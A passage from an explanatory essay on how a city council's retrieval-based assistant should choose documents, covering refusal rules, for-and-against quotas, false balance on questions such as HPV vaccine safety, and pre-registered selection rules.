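A refusal rule has to be based on more than the five retrieved documents. Suppose the assistant declines whenever fewer than two of the five oppose the charge. In the council's collection of nine supporting and three opposing documents, random draws would trigger a refusal 64% of the time (15.9% with no opposing document and 47.7% with one), even though the collection has three. Counting the supporting and opposing documents in the whole collection avoids this, and shows whether opposing documents are missing from the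 collection or the search failed to find them.

Refusals give a curator another kind of influence. An organisation that wants its assistant to say nothing about the charge could achieve this by leaving out one side. An assistant should therefore say what is missing and still answer the parts of the question that can be checked, such as how traffic changed in other cities.

### Equal numbers and unequal evidence

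A quota of two documents for and two against in a set of five suits a question on which the evidence or people's values are divided. If the question is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, the quota would reserve two of the five places for documents against the vaccine. If 5% of the relevant documents in a sound collection raised doubts, a random set of five would contain 0.25 of them on average, one-eighth as many as the quota requires. The agent's answer would describe a dispute that the quota had largely created.

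Journalists can also generate controversy by choosing sources, so Kennedy and Bero (1999) recorded whom press articles on passive smoking quoted and which research they cited. In a simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, a well-meaning journalist slowed the acceptance of a better treatment just by reporting one result for each side.

An assistant that refuses to answer whenever its documents all agree would also refuse to say that a vaccine is safe when all its documents say so. Agreement is a reason for suspicion when the selection rule is unknown, but it is evidence if the curator has published a rule that selects studies by their methods and not their results.

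For factual questions, systematic reviewers decide which studies qualify, rate how prone each is to error, and accept the result. On paracetamol, a quota that gave one place each to Prada's review and D'Antonio's would treat them as equals, but the dispute is about how much the sibling comparisons should count. A quota makes more sense for the parts of a question that evidence cannot settle, such as whether cleaner air is worth longer commutes.

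Someone has to decide which questions are contested and which have an accepted answer, and the distinction isn't obvious. Yang and colleagues tested only questions without an accepted answer, so their results can't be used to predict what balancing would do to a factual one. Wu and Saxena list vaccine safety among "genuinely contested questions", but in their example the unaltered answer on the HPV vaccine reports an established safety record.

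### Who sets the quota?

Whoever writes a balancing rule is also a curator. Yang and colleagues decided that each question has two sides, that each side gets two places and that neutral documents get one, although they did not tune this quota to the test questions. Their classifier learned to recognise "for" and "against" from documents on a particular list of controversies. They also took a stance score of zero as the target. With balancing alone, the answers from collections with added opposing documents scored between +0.010 and +0.048, close to the model's +0.043 with the original collection. Adding the warning generally brought the scores nearer to zero. The score does not show whether +0.04 was a bias to correct or a fair reading of the documents.

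When a quota sets how many documents must come from each side, the wording of the question matters as much as the numbers. "Should the city adopt a congestion charge?" has two sides, but "What should the city do about traffic?" also allows answers such as bus lanes, more expensive parking and doing nothing. A quota of documents for and against the charge would leave out most of these.

A curator can limit their own influence by letting someone else choose the quota, or by fixing the rule before reading the documents. Palpacuer and colleagues publicly registered their protocol in October 2016. When they later departed from it, for instance by lowering the minimum treatment length in one rule from five months to three, they listed the changes and the reasons.

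The council could also borrow the main idea of Palpacuer and colleagues and run the assistant under several reasonable rules for choosing documents: the staff's collection, the residents' association's, both together, with and without a quota. If the answer stays the same, the choice of rule matters little for that question. If it changes, the councillor should see the range of answers. The assistant has to produce several answers instead of one, and somebody still has to decide which rules count as reasonable. Palpacuer and colleagues published their data and code, so a reader who thinks their list left out a sensible rule can add it and run the analysis again.
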